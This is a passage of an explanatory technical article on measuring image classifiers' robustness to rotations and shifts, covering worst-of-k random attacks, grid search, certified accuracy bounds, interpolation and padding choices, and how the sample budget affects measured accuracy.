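# Worst-of-k random transformation attacks and certified guarantees as measures of geometric robustness

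## What geometric robustness means and which numbers measure it

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list of, for example, digits, animals or traffic signs. Geometric robustness means that the label stays correct when the picture turns, shifts or stretches a little. For example, a camera mounted two degrees off level should not change the label of a stop sign. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA start from this requirement for safety-critical image processing in *Certified geometric robustness* (2026).

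A tester can search for a transformation that causes a misclassification, or try to prove that none exists. The search overestimates robustness if it misses such a transformation, and the proof method underestimates it if it is too imprecise to verify a classifier that is in fact robust. The same network can therefore get two quite different scores, and interpreting them requires a few exact definitions.

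### A transformation as three numbers

Three numbers fix a rotation combined with a shift: an angle θ, a horizontal shift δu and a vertical shift δv. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2017), in *A Rotation and a Translation Suffice*, put the origin at the centre of the picture and move the pixel at (u, v) to

$$u' = u\cos\theta - v\sin\theta + \delta u, \qquad v' = u\sin\theta + v\cos\theta + \delta v.$$

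With θ = 30°, δu = 3 and δv = 0, the pixel ten steps to the right of the centre moves to (11.66, 5). No pixel has a horizontal coordinate of 11.66, so the formula alone does not produce a new image.

Software handles this by working backwards. For each pixel of the new picture, it undoes the shift and then the rotation, and looks up the brightness at the resulting point of the original. That point usually falls between pixels too, so bilinear interpolation computes its brightness as a weighted average of the four nearest original pixels, giving closer pixels more weight. If the point lies a fraction a of the way from one column to the next and a fraction b from one row to the next, the four weights are (1−a)(1−b), a(1−b), (1−a)b and ab.

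For example, we can calculate the brightness at (5, 2) in the new picture after a rotation of 30° with δu = 1 and δv = 0. Undoing the shift gives (4, 2), and turning back by 30° gives (4.464, −0.268). This point lies between columns 4 and 5 and between rows −1 and 0, so a = 0.464 and b = 0.732. We assume the four neighbours have the brightness values below, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

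| Original pixel | Brightness | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, −1) | 0.8 | 0.144 | 0.115 |
| (5, −1) | 0.0 | 0.124 | 0.000 |
| (4, 0) | 1.0 | 0.392 | 0.392 |
| (5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.340 | 0.170 |
| Sum | | 1.000 | 0.677 |

The new pixel gets the value 0.68. A slightly different angle would have given a slightly different value, so even a narrow range of angles contains infinitely many different pictures. The value also changes unevenly with the angle. *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019) tracks a single pixel of a handwritten digit through a rotation. Its brightness was 0.98 at 0.1 radians, 0.97 at 0.2, 0.92 at 0.4, 0.79 at 0.5 and 0.44 at 0.7. The brightness barely changes over roughly the first 11°, then drops by about a third of the full scale between about 29° and 40°.

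The definition must also specify what happens at the image border. A rotation leaves empty corners, which Engstrom and colleagues filled with black in their main experiments. Shifts can be implemented in several ways, so "robust to small shifts" can mean different things. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025), a study of vision transformers (a newer type of network that cuts the picture into patches), tests cyclic shifts, where whatever leaves on one side re-enters on the other; crop-shifts, where content drops out of view as it would for a moving camera; and shifts in steps of a sixth of a pixel with bilinear interpolation.

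### Worst-case accuracy

The transformation range, written R here, is the set of parameters that the tester allows. Engstrom and colleagues chose

$$R = \{(\theta, \delta u, \delta v) : |\theta| \le 30^\circ,\ |\delta u| \le 3,\ |\delta v| \le 3\}$$

for two standard collections of small pictures: MNIST, handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels, and CIFAR-10, colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes. Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, kept the same limits. The choice rests on a human judgement that every picture in the range still deserves its old label. A range that reached 180° would be a poor one for digits, since a 6 turns into a 9.

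A classifier misclassifies a picture when its top label differs from the true one. The loss is a finer measure, which grows as the network's output moves away from the correct answer. The common cross-entropy loss equals −ln q, where q is the probability that the network assigns to the true label, so it is 0.11 for q = 0.9 and 1.61 for q = 0.2. Misclassified pictures usually have a higher loss than correctly classified ones, but not always. Suppose one transformation leaves the true label at 0.40 and two wrong labels at 0.30 each. The classifier is right, and the loss is 0.92. If another transformation leaves the true label at 0.45 and one wrong label at 0.55, the classifier is wrong, although the loss is only 0.80.

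Now let C be the classifier, T(x; θ, δu, δv) the transformed version of picture x, and (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) the test pictures with their true labels. Then

$$\text{worst-case accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{\, i : C(T(x_i;\theta,\delta u,\delta v)) = y_i \ \text{ for all } (\theta,\delta u,\delta v)\in R \,\}.$$

This measure is strict because it requires a correct classification for all transformations in the range. An image misclassified only in a narrow range of angles around 17° counts as a failure, just like one misclassified at every angle. The failing fraction p(x), the probability that one random transformation of x leads to a misclassification, distinguishes these cases, and averaging it over the test set gives a much lower error rate. Engstrom and colleagues measured both on an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network. It classified 92.62% of the unmodified test images correctly and 60.93%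 after a random transformation. Only 2.80% were classified correctly at every point of a regular grid over the range.

The 2.80% figure is only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, because the grid doesn't test the transformations between its points. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) uses the same "for all" definition for pixel noise, where each pixel may change by a small amount, and notes that checking it exactly is generally computationally intractable. Testers therefore compute bounds on worst-case accuracy instead.

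### Bounds from above and below

For each picture, a worst-of-k attack draws k transformations at random from the range and keeps the one that gives the model the highest loss. The number k is the sample budget. Grid search instead tries every point on a regular grid, which is practical here because only three numbers vary. It would be infeasible over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 picture. Attacked accuracy is the share of test pictures that the classifier still gets right after an attack.

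A certificate is a proof that the network labels a given picture correctly under every transformation in the range. A program called a verifier searches for this proof, typically by building a simple shape that encloses all the transformed pictures and showing that the network's answer is correct throughout that shape. A verifier is sound if it never certifies a picture that is not robust. It may still fail to certify a robust picture, because the enclosing shape also contains pictures that no rotation or shift can produce. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that have a certificate.

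An invented test set of 100 pictures shows how the three accuracies line up.

| Pictures | Situation | Attacked | Worst-case | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Wrong before any transformation | no | no | no |
| 30 | The attack finds a failing transformation | no | no | no |
| 6 | A failing transformation exists, but the attack misses it | yes | no | no |
| 11 | None exists, but the verifier finds no proof | yes | yes | no |
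| 45 | The verifier proves that none exists | yes | yes | yes |
| Total counted as correct | | 62 | 56 | 45 |

Every picture with a sound certificate is robust, and every robust picture survives any attack, however clever. Hence

certified accuracy ≤ worst-case accuracy ≤ attacked accuracy.

The tester sees only 62 and 45 and cannot tell the group of 6 from the group of 11. More search can only move pictures out of the 6, which lowers the upper figure, and a sharper verifier can only move pictures out of the 11, which raises the lower one. This holds only if both figures refer to the same network, pictures and range, with the same interpolation and treatment of borders. If an attack breaks a certified picture, one of those conditions has failed or the verifier has a bug, so running an attack is worthwhile even when proofs are available.

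The interval between certified and attacked accuracy can be wide. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports both for pixel noise on CIFAR-10, using AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, for the upper figure. For the smallest amount of noise, certified accuracy was 69.9% and attacked accuracy was 76.1%. For three times as much noise, they were 40.4% and 62.6%, and the true value could lie anywhere in that 22-point range.

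### Why protection against pixel noise does not carry over

Much of the research on robustness concerns noise that changes no pixel by more than a limit ε. On a scale from 0 to 1, the customary limits are 0.3 for MNIST and 0.031 for CIFAR-10. Even a small shift or rotation can change pixels by more than the CIFAR-10 limit. Consider a sharp vertical boundary between black and white. Under bilinear interpolation, a sideways shift of s pixels (with s below one) changes a pixel at that boundary by s, so a shift of about a thirtieth of a pixel reaches the CIFAR-10 limit. Rotation has the same effect away from the centre. In a picture 32 pixels wide, a turn of one degree moves the outermost pixels by 16 × π/180, or 0.28 of a pixel, so pixels at a sharp edge there can change by up to nine times the limit.

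Rowe and colleagues compared every CIFAR-10 test image with a scaled, rotated and shifted copy of itself. No copy stayed within the usual noise limits, although a person would see the same object in both images. A guarantee that covers all noise up to ε therefore leaves out almost all the transformations that a geometric test uses.

There is only poor evidence that training against noise makes a network steadier in general, which is how the guarantee might still help indirectly. In Engstrom and colleagues' grid search, networks trained to withstand pixel noise had 1.20% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 26.02% after ordinary training, and 6.02% on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.80%. Rowe and colleagues used different networks and a grid of 300 transformations. Their noise-trained CIFAR-10 model had 18.51% accuracy, compared with 25.94% for an ordinarily trained one. Their noise-trained MNIST model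 had 96.07% accuracy under a standard noise attack but 0.58% under rotations and shifts.

In experiments by Balunović and colleagues, training for provable noise resistance gave almost no protection against shifts. They tried 100 random shifts of up to two pixels on each MNIST picture that the network had classified correctly. At least one shift caused an error for 51% of those pictures with a provable noise defence and 52% with no defence. Adding randomly shifted pictures to the training data reduced this to 4%.

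These networks are small and the measurements are several years old, but work from 2026 reports similar results. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) extends certification to changes of camera position and applies it to networks from a verification competition, some of them trained against noise. For a camera tilt (pitch) of up to five degrees, the verifier certified 5% of the MNIST cases, 10% of the CIFAR-10 cases and none of the traffic signs. The paper treats this as a sign of high vulnerability, which somewhat overstates the result. The percentages are lower bounds on the share of robust cases, and 178 verification runs on the traffic signs hit the time limit. The uncertified cases lack a guarantee, but some may still be robust.

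### Where the test came from

Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Manitest*, approached the matter from the other end. They fixed no range in advance and asked how far one has to move a picture before the classifier changes its answer:

$$\Delta(I; f) = \min_{\tau}\ \frac{d(e,\tau)}{\lVert I\rVert} \quad \text{subject to } f(I_\tau) \ne f(I).$$

Here f is the classifier, I the picture, I_τ the picture after transformation τ, e the transformation that does nothing, and d a distance between transformations. A large Δ means that f is robust to transformations of I. Fawzi and Frossard measured d by adding up the small pixel changes along the shortest path of intermediate pictures. They needed such a measure because degrees and pixels can't be meaningfully added, and the plain pixel difference between two pictures is misleading. That difference stops growing once an object no longer overlaps its old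 position, so a modest shift and a large shift combined with a rotation can be the same distance from the original. Their algorithm searches a grid of transformations outward from the original picture and stops at the first one that changes the label.

They found that accuracy on unmodified images is a weak guide to robustness. Two of their CIFAR-10 networks, with two and three layers, had similar test errors (25.0% and 22.7%), but the three-layer network had a much higher invariance score. Barely visible transformations still fooled that network on images of average or below-average robustness.

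Engstrom and colleagues asked whether any transformation within a fixed range makes the classifier fail on a given picture. The first version of their paper, from 2017, reported that most grid points were harmless but a sizeable share fooled each classifier, so a few random draws should often include a harmful one. Their worst-of-k adversary therefore tries k random transformations and keeps the one with the highest loss. It requires running the network and computing the loss, but no knowledge of the network's inner workings. The version published in 2019 as *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* relies mainly on k = 10. Ten draws per picture reduced the ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 92.62% to 20.13%, while the grid search reduced it to 2.80%.

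## Running a worst-of-k test step by step

The random search that cut the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 20.13% takes about a dozen lines of code. The version below tests every picture once unmodified and then k times, each time after a different random transformation.

```
choose a range R, a sample budget k and a random seed
survived = 0
for each test picture x with true label y:
    failed = (the classifier's label for x is not y)
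    repeat k times:
        draw θ, δu, δv at random from R
        x' = x rotated by θ, then shifted by (δu, δv)
        run the classifier on x'
        if its label for x' is not y: failed = true
        save θ, δu, δv, the label and the loss
    if not failed: survived = survived + 1
attacked accuracy = survived / number of test pictures
```

Unlike the definition in the previous section, the pseudocode also tests the unmodified picture, and it counts a picture as failed if the network misclassifies any version of it, instead of checking only the draw with the highest loss. Most of the other lines also involve a choice, and testers who choose differently can get quite different accuracies from the same network.

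### The range

Engstrom and colleagues limited shifts to roughly 10% of the picture size in each direction. This came to 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 24 pixels for 299 × 299 pictures from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The exact share ranged from 8.0% of an ImageNet picture to 10.7% of an MNIST picture. They limited rotations to 30° on all three datasets.

MadryLab's *Adversarial rotations and translations for CIFAR10*, the code released with the paper, sets the range with three limits (3, 3 and 30) and the budget at ten random tries. The documentation for two general attack libraries, Foolbox (*Decision-based attacks*) and CleverHans (*attacks module*), lists the same attack with different defaults.

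| Code | Rotation | Shift each way | Default search |
|---|---|---|---|
| MadryLab | ±30° | 3 pixels | 10 random draws |
| Foolbox | ±5° | 5 pixels | regular grid, 10 values per parameter |
| CleverHans | ±30° | 10% of the picture | regular grid, 2 × 2 × 6 = 24 points |

Both libraries sample at random only if the user turns that option on. Naming the library therefore doesn't identify the test, so a tester should always publish the limits and the search method with the result.

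A slightly wider range may change the result a lot. In Engstrom and colleagues' grid search, shifts of up to 3 pixels left an ordinary MNIST network with 89.80% accuracy. In *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020) allowed shifts of up to 4 pixels and ran a worst-of-100 attack, which left their undefended MNIST network with 3% accuracy. The networks also differed, so the extra pixel may not explain the whole gap, but the two figures measure different things.

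### Drawing the parameters

Testers usually draw each parameter independently and uniformly between its limits. Any other distribution over the range would also give a valid upper estimate of worst-case accuracy, because every failure found is real. The distribution affects how quickly failures are found, and it changes the failing fraction p(x), which is the probability of failure under that distribution. A tester who expects a camera to tilt by 5° far more often than by 25° might report p(x) for a bell-shaped distribution and still use uniform draws for the attack.

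The unmodified picture belongs to the range, so a classifier that gets it wrong has failed the worst-case test. Uniform draws rarely come close to it, however. All three parameters fall within the central sixth of their ranges (within 5° and half a pixel of zero) in only one draw out of 216, and a draw practically never lands on exactly zero. Engstrom and colleagues did not count the unmodified picture in their random attacks. When an attack does count it, accuracy under that attack can't exceed ordinary accuracy. But an ImageNet network that they had trained on randomly rotated and shifted pictures classified 65.96% of the unmodified test pictures correctly, 68.60% after one random transformation, and 66.05% under an attack that followed the gradient of the loss for 200 steps.

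Their grid search does include the unmodified picture. It uses 5 values for each shift and 31 for the angle, and since these are odd numbers of equally spaced values, the middle one is always zero. For random draws, the remedy costs one extra run of the network per picture. (Some published tables leave out pictures that the network already misclassifies, which changes the denominator.)

Each test picture should get its own k draws. This is how the attack works in the code for *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* by Tramèr and Boneh (2019), which borrows parts from MadryLab's. Using the same ten transformations for all pictures would give the same accuracy on average, but the result of a single run would be less reliable. If those ten happened to be mild, the whole test set would get an easy test. With separate draws, good and bad luck largely cancel out. Let sᵢ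 be the probability that picture i survives its k draws. For a fixed set of n test pictures, the variance of the attacked accuracy is then

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i(1-s_i) \;\le\; \frac{1}{4n}.$$

The standard deviation between runs is thus at most 0.5 percentage points with the 10,000 test pictures in MadryLab's settings. It can reach 1.6 points with the 1,000 pictures in Tramèr and Boneh's evaluation script, which is enough to reverse the ranking of two similar networks.

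Fixing the random seed makes a run repeatable. MadryLab's settings list two seeds for training and none for the attack, so a second evaluation of the same network may give a slightly different result. Saving the drawn parameters is safer than saving the seed, because a new software version may produce different draws from the same seed. Saved draws also allow a fairer comparison of two networks, because both can be tested on the same transformations of each image.

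A tester who runs several seeds has to decide how to combine the results. Fischer and colleagues attacked each of 1,000 pictures three times and computed accuracy over all 3,000 attacked pictures, which averages three worst-of-100 results. Counting a picture as failed if any of its three attacks succeeded would have turned the test into a worst-of-300 attack.

### From three numbers to a new picture

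The formula in the previous section rotates first and shifts second, which keeps the shift within its limits. The reverse order produces a different image and a different range of shifts. For example, if a tester shifts the content by (3, 3) and then rotates the result by 30° about the centre of the frame, the rotation also turns the shift, which becomes (1.10, 4.10). This moves the content more than 4 pixels in one direction, although the nominal limit was 3.

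Software can rotate and shift a picture in two separate steps or in one combined step. Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 code uses separate steps: it adds a 16-pixel black border on every side, rotates the picture with bilinear interpolation, shifts it with a second bilinear interpolation, and cuts out the central 32 × 32 pixels. The border keeps any corner that the rotation pushes out of the frame, so the shift can bring it back in. However, interpolating twice blurs the picture more than interpolating once. We can see this by moving a white line one pixel to the right in two ways. The line is one pixel wide on a black background, with brightness values 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 across it.

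| Operation | Result |
|---|---|
| One shift by 1 pixel | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| First shift by half a pixel | 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Second shift by half a pixel | 0, 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 |

The line has moved by the same distance in both cases, but after two interpolations it is half as bright and three times as wide. Fischer and colleagues discuss the same effect for rotations. Rotating a picture and then rotating it back does not restore the original, because each rotation interpolates the pixels. It is therefore better to compute each pixel's combined position first and interpolate once, always from the original picture. This matters most when the attack accompanies a certificate, because the certificate covers only the pictures that its own interpolation method can produce.

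Interpolation produces fractional brightness values, but cameras and image files usually store whole numbers from 0 to 255. Rounding to these 8-bit values changes a pixel by at most half a step, or 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is about a sixteenth of the usual CIFAR-10 noise limit, so rounding can only change the label of a picture on which the classifier is nearly undecided. Tramèr and Boneh's code doesn't round, while Fischer and colleagues include rounding in their error estimates. If the deployed system receives 8-bit pictures, a tester should round the transformed pictures too. Otherwise, some failures might occur only on pictures that the system could never receive.

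### What fills the empty corners

A 30° rotation about the centre pushes 15.5% of a square picture out of the frame and leaves empty corners of the same total area. Engstrom and colleagues fill these corners with black by setting the pixels to zero, but zero is black only if the tester transforms the picture before normalising it. Many networks take pictures with the average colour already subtracted, and in those pictures zero is the average colour.

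Black corners can also affect how the network processes the rest of the picture. In Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 code, the network first rescales each transformed picture using that picture's mean and standard deviation. Black corners usually lower the mean, which changes the values passed to later layers, even for pixels at the centre.

The drop in accuracy might therefore come from lost content and not from the rotation itself. To test this, Engstrom and colleagues placed each picture on a larger black canvas so that no transformation in the range could push any of it out of view. In MadryLab's code, the canvas for CIFAR-10 measures 64 × 64 pixels. They trained new networks on the enlarged pictures and repeated the attacks, with these results for ordinary training:

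| Data set and border | Unmodified | One random draw | Worst-of-10 | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, cropped | 92.62% | 60.93% | 20.13% | 2.80% |
| CIFAR-10, black canvas | 91.81% | 70.23% | 25.51% | 6.55% |
| ImageNet, cropped | 75.96% | 63.39% | 47.83% | 31.42% |
| ImageNet, black canvas | 73.60% | 46.59% | 29.51% | 15.38% |

On CIFAR-10, the worst of ten random transformations lowered accuracy by 66 percentage points when a canvas kept the whole picture in view, compared with 72 points with cropping. Lost content can therefore explain only a small part of the drop. On ImageNet, the canvas made the network considerably less robust, but the cause is hard to isolate because the network was retrained when the border changed. With the canvas, CIFAR-10 accuracy rose from 66.17% to 83.38% under a grid search over shifts alone, but fell from 24.71% to 12.44% under a grid search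 over rotations alone.

Mirror padding fills the empty area with a reflection of the picture at its edge. This avoids black corners but can duplicate part of an object near the edge. Engstrom and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-10 with six networks that they had trained on randomly rotated and shifted pictures, one for each combination of two random transformation settings and three ways of filling the corners of the training pictures. The table gives the results for the first setting, and the second produced the same pattern.

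| Fill during training | Grid search, black fill | Grid search, mirrored fill |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 59.87% | 40.55% |
| Mirrored | 41.46% | 53.95% |
| Either, at random | 56.95% | 52.60% |

In both settings, a network trained with one kind of fill lost between 12 and 20 points when the test used the other, so these networks had partly learned to cope with corners filled in one particular way. Testing with only the fill used in training would overstate how well they handle rotation in general. For the ordinarily trained network, the same experiment gave 8.08% with black fill and 5.37% with mirrored fill. The main results list 2.80% for a network with the same accuracy on unmodified pictures and nominally the same set-up, so a difference of a few points between two fills may not mean much.

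### Which draw counts as the worst

Fischer and colleagues keep only the draw with the highest loss and check whether the network misclassifies the picture under that draw. This can miss a misclassification under one of the other draws. In the following invented example, a ten-class network classifies one photograph of a cat under ten random transformations.

| Draw | Angle | Shift (δu, δv) | Probability of "cat" | Strongest rival | Loss | Correct? |
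|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.4° | (−0.8, 2.1) | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.07 | yes |
| 2 | −27.9° | (1.6, −2.7) | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.92 | yes |
| 3 | 3.1° | (2.9, 0.4) | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.03 | yes |
| 4 | −8.6° | (−2.2, −1.5) | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.13 | yes |
| 5 | 21.7° | (0.3, −0.9) | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.80 | **no** |
| 6 | −15.2° | (−1.1, 2.8) | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.34 | yes |
| 7 | 29.0° | (−2.6, 1.2) | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.65 | yes |
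| 8 | −1.9° | (0.7, −2.0) | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.02 | yes |
| 9 | 16.5° | (2.4, 1.9) | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.45 | yes |
| 10 | −22.3° | (−0.5, 0.6) | 0.79 | 0.15 | 0.24 | yes |

Draw 2 has the highest loss, but "cat" is still the top label because the other nine classes split the remaining 0.60 probability evenly, at about 0.067 each. Draw 5 has a lower loss, but one other class has a higher probability than "cat". An attack that selects the draw with the highest loss selects draw 2, so the picture counts as robust even though the network misclassified it in draw 5.

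The two rules can disagree only when the loss lies between ln 2 (about 0.69) and ln C, where C is the number of classes. If the loss is below ln 2, the true class has a probability above one half, so the draw is correct. A draw with a loss above ln C is wrong, because the true class then has a probability below 1/C and the top class always has at least 1/C. Between these values, a draw can be either correct or wrong. The interval is empty for two classes, runs from 0.69 to 2.30 for ten, and from 0.69 to 6.91 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, a single draw with a loss above 2.30 therefore makes both rules count the picture as failed. Disagreement should be rare for a network that gives confident answers, including wrong ones, and more common for one that spreads its probabilities across classes.

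Attacked accuracy should count any misclassification as a failure, because a single wrong label shows that the picture is not robust, whatever the loss. The highest-loss rule can only overestimate accuracy, since every failure it counts is also a failure under the first rule. Loss is more useful in training, where a network can also learn from pictures it classifies correctly but with low confidence.

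In Tramèr and Boneh's code, a misclassified draw always replaces a correctly classified one, whatever their losses, and is never replaced by one. This rule affects the reported accuracy because the program computes accuracy by running the network again on the saved transformation. The program compares each new draw's loss with the highest loss so far, including losses from correctly classified draws. As a result, it doesn't always save the misclassified draw with the highest loss, but this doesn't change the number of failures.

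To rank draws by a single score, a tester can subtract the true class's probability from the highest probability among the other classes. This margin is positive exactly when the network is wrong. It is −0.33 for draw 2 and +0.10 for draw 5, so draw 5 correctly ranks as worse.

### Cost and access

Each draw takes one forward pass, which is one run of the network from picture to output. A worst-of-10 test on 10,000 pictures takes 100,000 passes, plus 10,000 for the unmodified pictures. Engstrom and colleagues' grid has 5 × 5 × 31 = 775 points and would take 7.75 million passes on the same pictures. Their gradient attack takes 200 steps per picture, and each step needs both a forward pass and a backward pass, which computes how the loss would change with the transformation's parameters.

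No draw depends on the result of an earlier one, so a tester can generate all the transformed pictures in advance and run them in large batches. Stopping at the first misclassification, as Foolbox does by default, saves passes on fragile pictures. In the cat example, the attack would have ended after draw 5. The attacked accuracy stays the same, but the tester loses the fraction of draws that fail (one in ten for the cat), which is the simplest estimate of p(x).

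A tester needs only the network's probability for the true class to apply the highest-loss rule, and only its top label to count misclassifications. The attack therefore works on a commercial system that the tester can reach only over the internet. It also works when pixel values are rounded to 8 bits. This rounding would block a gradient attack, because a tiny change in the angle usually leaves a rounded pixel unchanged.

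The search takes little compute in a test but much more in training, where it has to run again for every picture in every round. Engstrom and colleagues found that training on the worst of ten draws took about six times as long as ordinary training. The choice of k for a test depends on how fast accuracy falls with additional draws, which the next section covers.

### Checking that the picture keeps its label

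All these figures assume that a person would still give the transformed picture its original label. In *Beyond Lp Norms*, Sehwag, Stokes and Zhang ran worst-of-50 attacks with 24 kinds of transformation, including blur, snow and fog, and limited the strength of each to preserve image quality. They also avoided MNIST and CIFAR-10 because, at such low resolution, even the mildest weather or blur effects often distort a picture heavily. Rotations and shifts are gentler, but they can still push an object near the edge out of the frame. A shift of 3 pixels both horizontally and vertically leaves 82% of a CIFAR-10 picture in the frame.

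Before the attack, a tester can check the range by viewing a few dozen pictures at its eight extreme combinations, such as +30° with a shift of (3, −3). If people can't recognise some of them, the range is too wide. After the attack, the tester can show people a random sample of the misclassified pictures without the original or the label. The tester should mix in some unmodified pictures, because people misread a few small photographs even when they are unmodified. If people recognise all of 100 randomly chosen failures, the share of unrecognisable pictures among all failures is below 3% with 95% confidence.

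If people misread five more per hundred of the transformed pictures than of the unmodified ones, the result needs a correction. For the CIFAR-10 network whose accuracy fell from 92.62% to 20.13%, unreadable pictures may account for 5% of the 72-point drop, or 3.6 points. The true correction may be smaller, because a picture with one unreadable failing draw may have another failing draw that people can read. The tester can check this only by keeping all k draws, not just the worst one.

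## How the number of samples changes the measured accuracy

The cat photograph in the previous section failed on one of ten random transformations. With ten new draws, the same attack might have found no failure. If a tenth of the transformation range leads to a misclassification, all ten draws miss it in 35% of runs. The measured accuracy therefore depends on the number of samples k as well as on the network.

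### The chance of missing a failure

For a picture with failing fraction p(x), or p for short, the label stays correct under one random transformation with probability 1 − p. Because the draws are independent, the probability that the label stays correct in all k of them is

$$\Pr(\text{miss}) = (1-p)^k.$$

This holds when any misclassification counts as a failure, as in Barbany Mayor's *Affine-Invariant Robust Training* (2020). The highest-loss rule misses slightly more failures.

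| Failing fraction p | Miss at k = 10 | Miss at k = 100 | Miss at k = 1,000 | Draws for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10.7% | 2 in 10 billion | practically never | 14 |
| 0.01 | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% | 299 |
| 0.001 | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% | 2,995 |

The last column comes from requiring (1 − p)^k ≤ 0.05, which gives k ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is −3.00 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p, the minimum k is about 3/p. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for assuring AI systems, lists the same 299 and 2,995 trials for rates of 0.01 and 0.001. With only 1/p draws, about 37% of runs miss the failure.

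When three parameters vary at once, p can easily be small. Suppose a picture fails only within a 1° window of angles, whatever the shift. That window is a sixtieth of the range from −30° to 30°, so 179 draws have a 95% chance of hitting it at least once. If the failure also requires each of the two shifts to fall within a particular half-pixel window of its six-pixel range, p drops to about 0.0001, and a 95% chance requires about 25,900 draws.

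### From one picture to a test set

Averaging the survival probability over the n test pictures gives the expected attacked accuracy:

$$A(k) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(1-p(x_i)\bigr)^k.$$

For k = 1, this is the average of 1 − p(x). *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) defines probabilistic robustness as the corresponding quantity for random pixel noise and contrasts it with the worst case. A worst-of-k attack falls between the two, because a larger k gives more weight to rare failures.

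The expected accuracy can only fall as k grows. One more draw lowers it by

$$A(k)-A(k+1) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i)\bigl(1-p(x_i)\bigr)^k \ge 0,$$

which is the expected share of pictures whose first failure comes on draw k + 1. This share gets smaller with every draw, so the curve always flattens, even when it still has far to fall. A tester who sees accuracy drop by only a tenth of a point between 90 and 100 draws can't conclude that it has reached its floor. The measured accuracy also can't rise if the tester adds draws to those already made. It can rise by chance if the tester starts again with new ones.

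As k goes to infinity, every picture with p(x) > 0 eventually fails, and A(k) tends to the share of pictures with p(x) = 0. For ordinary networks, that share is the worst-case accuracy. Their outputs change continuously with the pixels, and bilinear interpolation changes the pixels continuously with the angle and the shift. So if a wrong label scores strictly higher than the true one at some transformation, it also does at all sufficiently similar transformations. These fill a small but nonzero volume of the range, so p(x) is positive. Only exact ties between two labels, or rounding of the pixel values, can produce exceptions. This limit gives no bound on the number of draws needed, since the volume can be extremely small.

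### How unevenly failures are spread

Engstrom and colleagues measured accuracy on one random draw, under worst-of-10 and on their 775-point grid, so the formula can be compared with results from real networks. The table covers the networks that had no special training against rotations and shifts. The "noise-trained" networks were trained to withstand pixel noise, and the "no crops" networks were trained without random cropping, which is standard for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The third column is the one-draw accuracy raised to the tenth power, which is what worst-of-10 would give if every picture had the same p.

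| Network | One random draw | Worst-of-10 if all p were equal | Worst-of-10, measured | 775-point grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 94.23% | 55.2% | 73.32% | 26.02% |
| MNIST, noise-trained | 88.02% | 27.9% | 51.18% | 1.20% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 60.93% | 0.7% | 20.13% | 2.80% |
| CIFAR-10, no crops | 54.64% | 0.2% | 15.04% | 1.86% |
| CIFAR-10, noise-trained | 58.33% | 0.5% | 19.38% | 6.02% |
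| ImageNet, standard | 63.39% | 1.0% | 47.83% | 31.42% |
| ImageNet, no crops | 59.09% | 0.5% | 35.52% | 16.52% |

All seven networks were much more accurate under worst-of-10 than they would be if p, the chance that a random transformation makes the network misclassify a picture, were the same for every picture. The failures must therefore be concentrated in some of the pictures. For the standard CIFAR-10 network, p averages 0.39. If every picture had p = 0.39, worst-of-10 accuracy would be about 0.7%. If half the pictures had p = 0.78 and the other half p = 0, the average would be the same, but accuracy would not fall below 50% however many transformations were sampled. The measured accuracy, 20.13%, is between these two figures.

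The grid results show that the concentration is far from complete. On MNIST, 5.77% of the pictures were misclassified after a single random draw, while 73.98% were misclassified somewhere on the grid. The pictures that failed on the grid thus had an average p of at most 0.0577/0.7398, or about 8%. The corresponding limit for the standard CIFAR-10 network is 40%. Single draws and worst-of-10 runs are therefore a much better guide to the worst case on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST.

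Engstrom and colleagues also plotted the share of grid points at which each picture fails. Most pictures failed at only a few points, but a sizeable minority failed at a fifth of them or more. For MNIST, that minority was about 10% of the pictures the network had originally classified correctly. If we take the share of failing grid points as an estimate of p, ten random draws have at least an 89% chance of finding a failure for each of these pictures. They account for about 9 of the 26 percentage points by which worst-of-10 lowered MNIST accuracy. The other 17 points come from pictures with a smaller p, many of which would be classified correctly on all ten draws in a second run.

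### Accuracy at every budget from one run

A tester who has saved n draws per picture doesn't need a new run for each smaller budget. Suppose m of the n draws failed. If we pick k of the n draws at random, without picking any twice, the probability that we pick no failure is

$$\hat{s}_k = \binom{n-m}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

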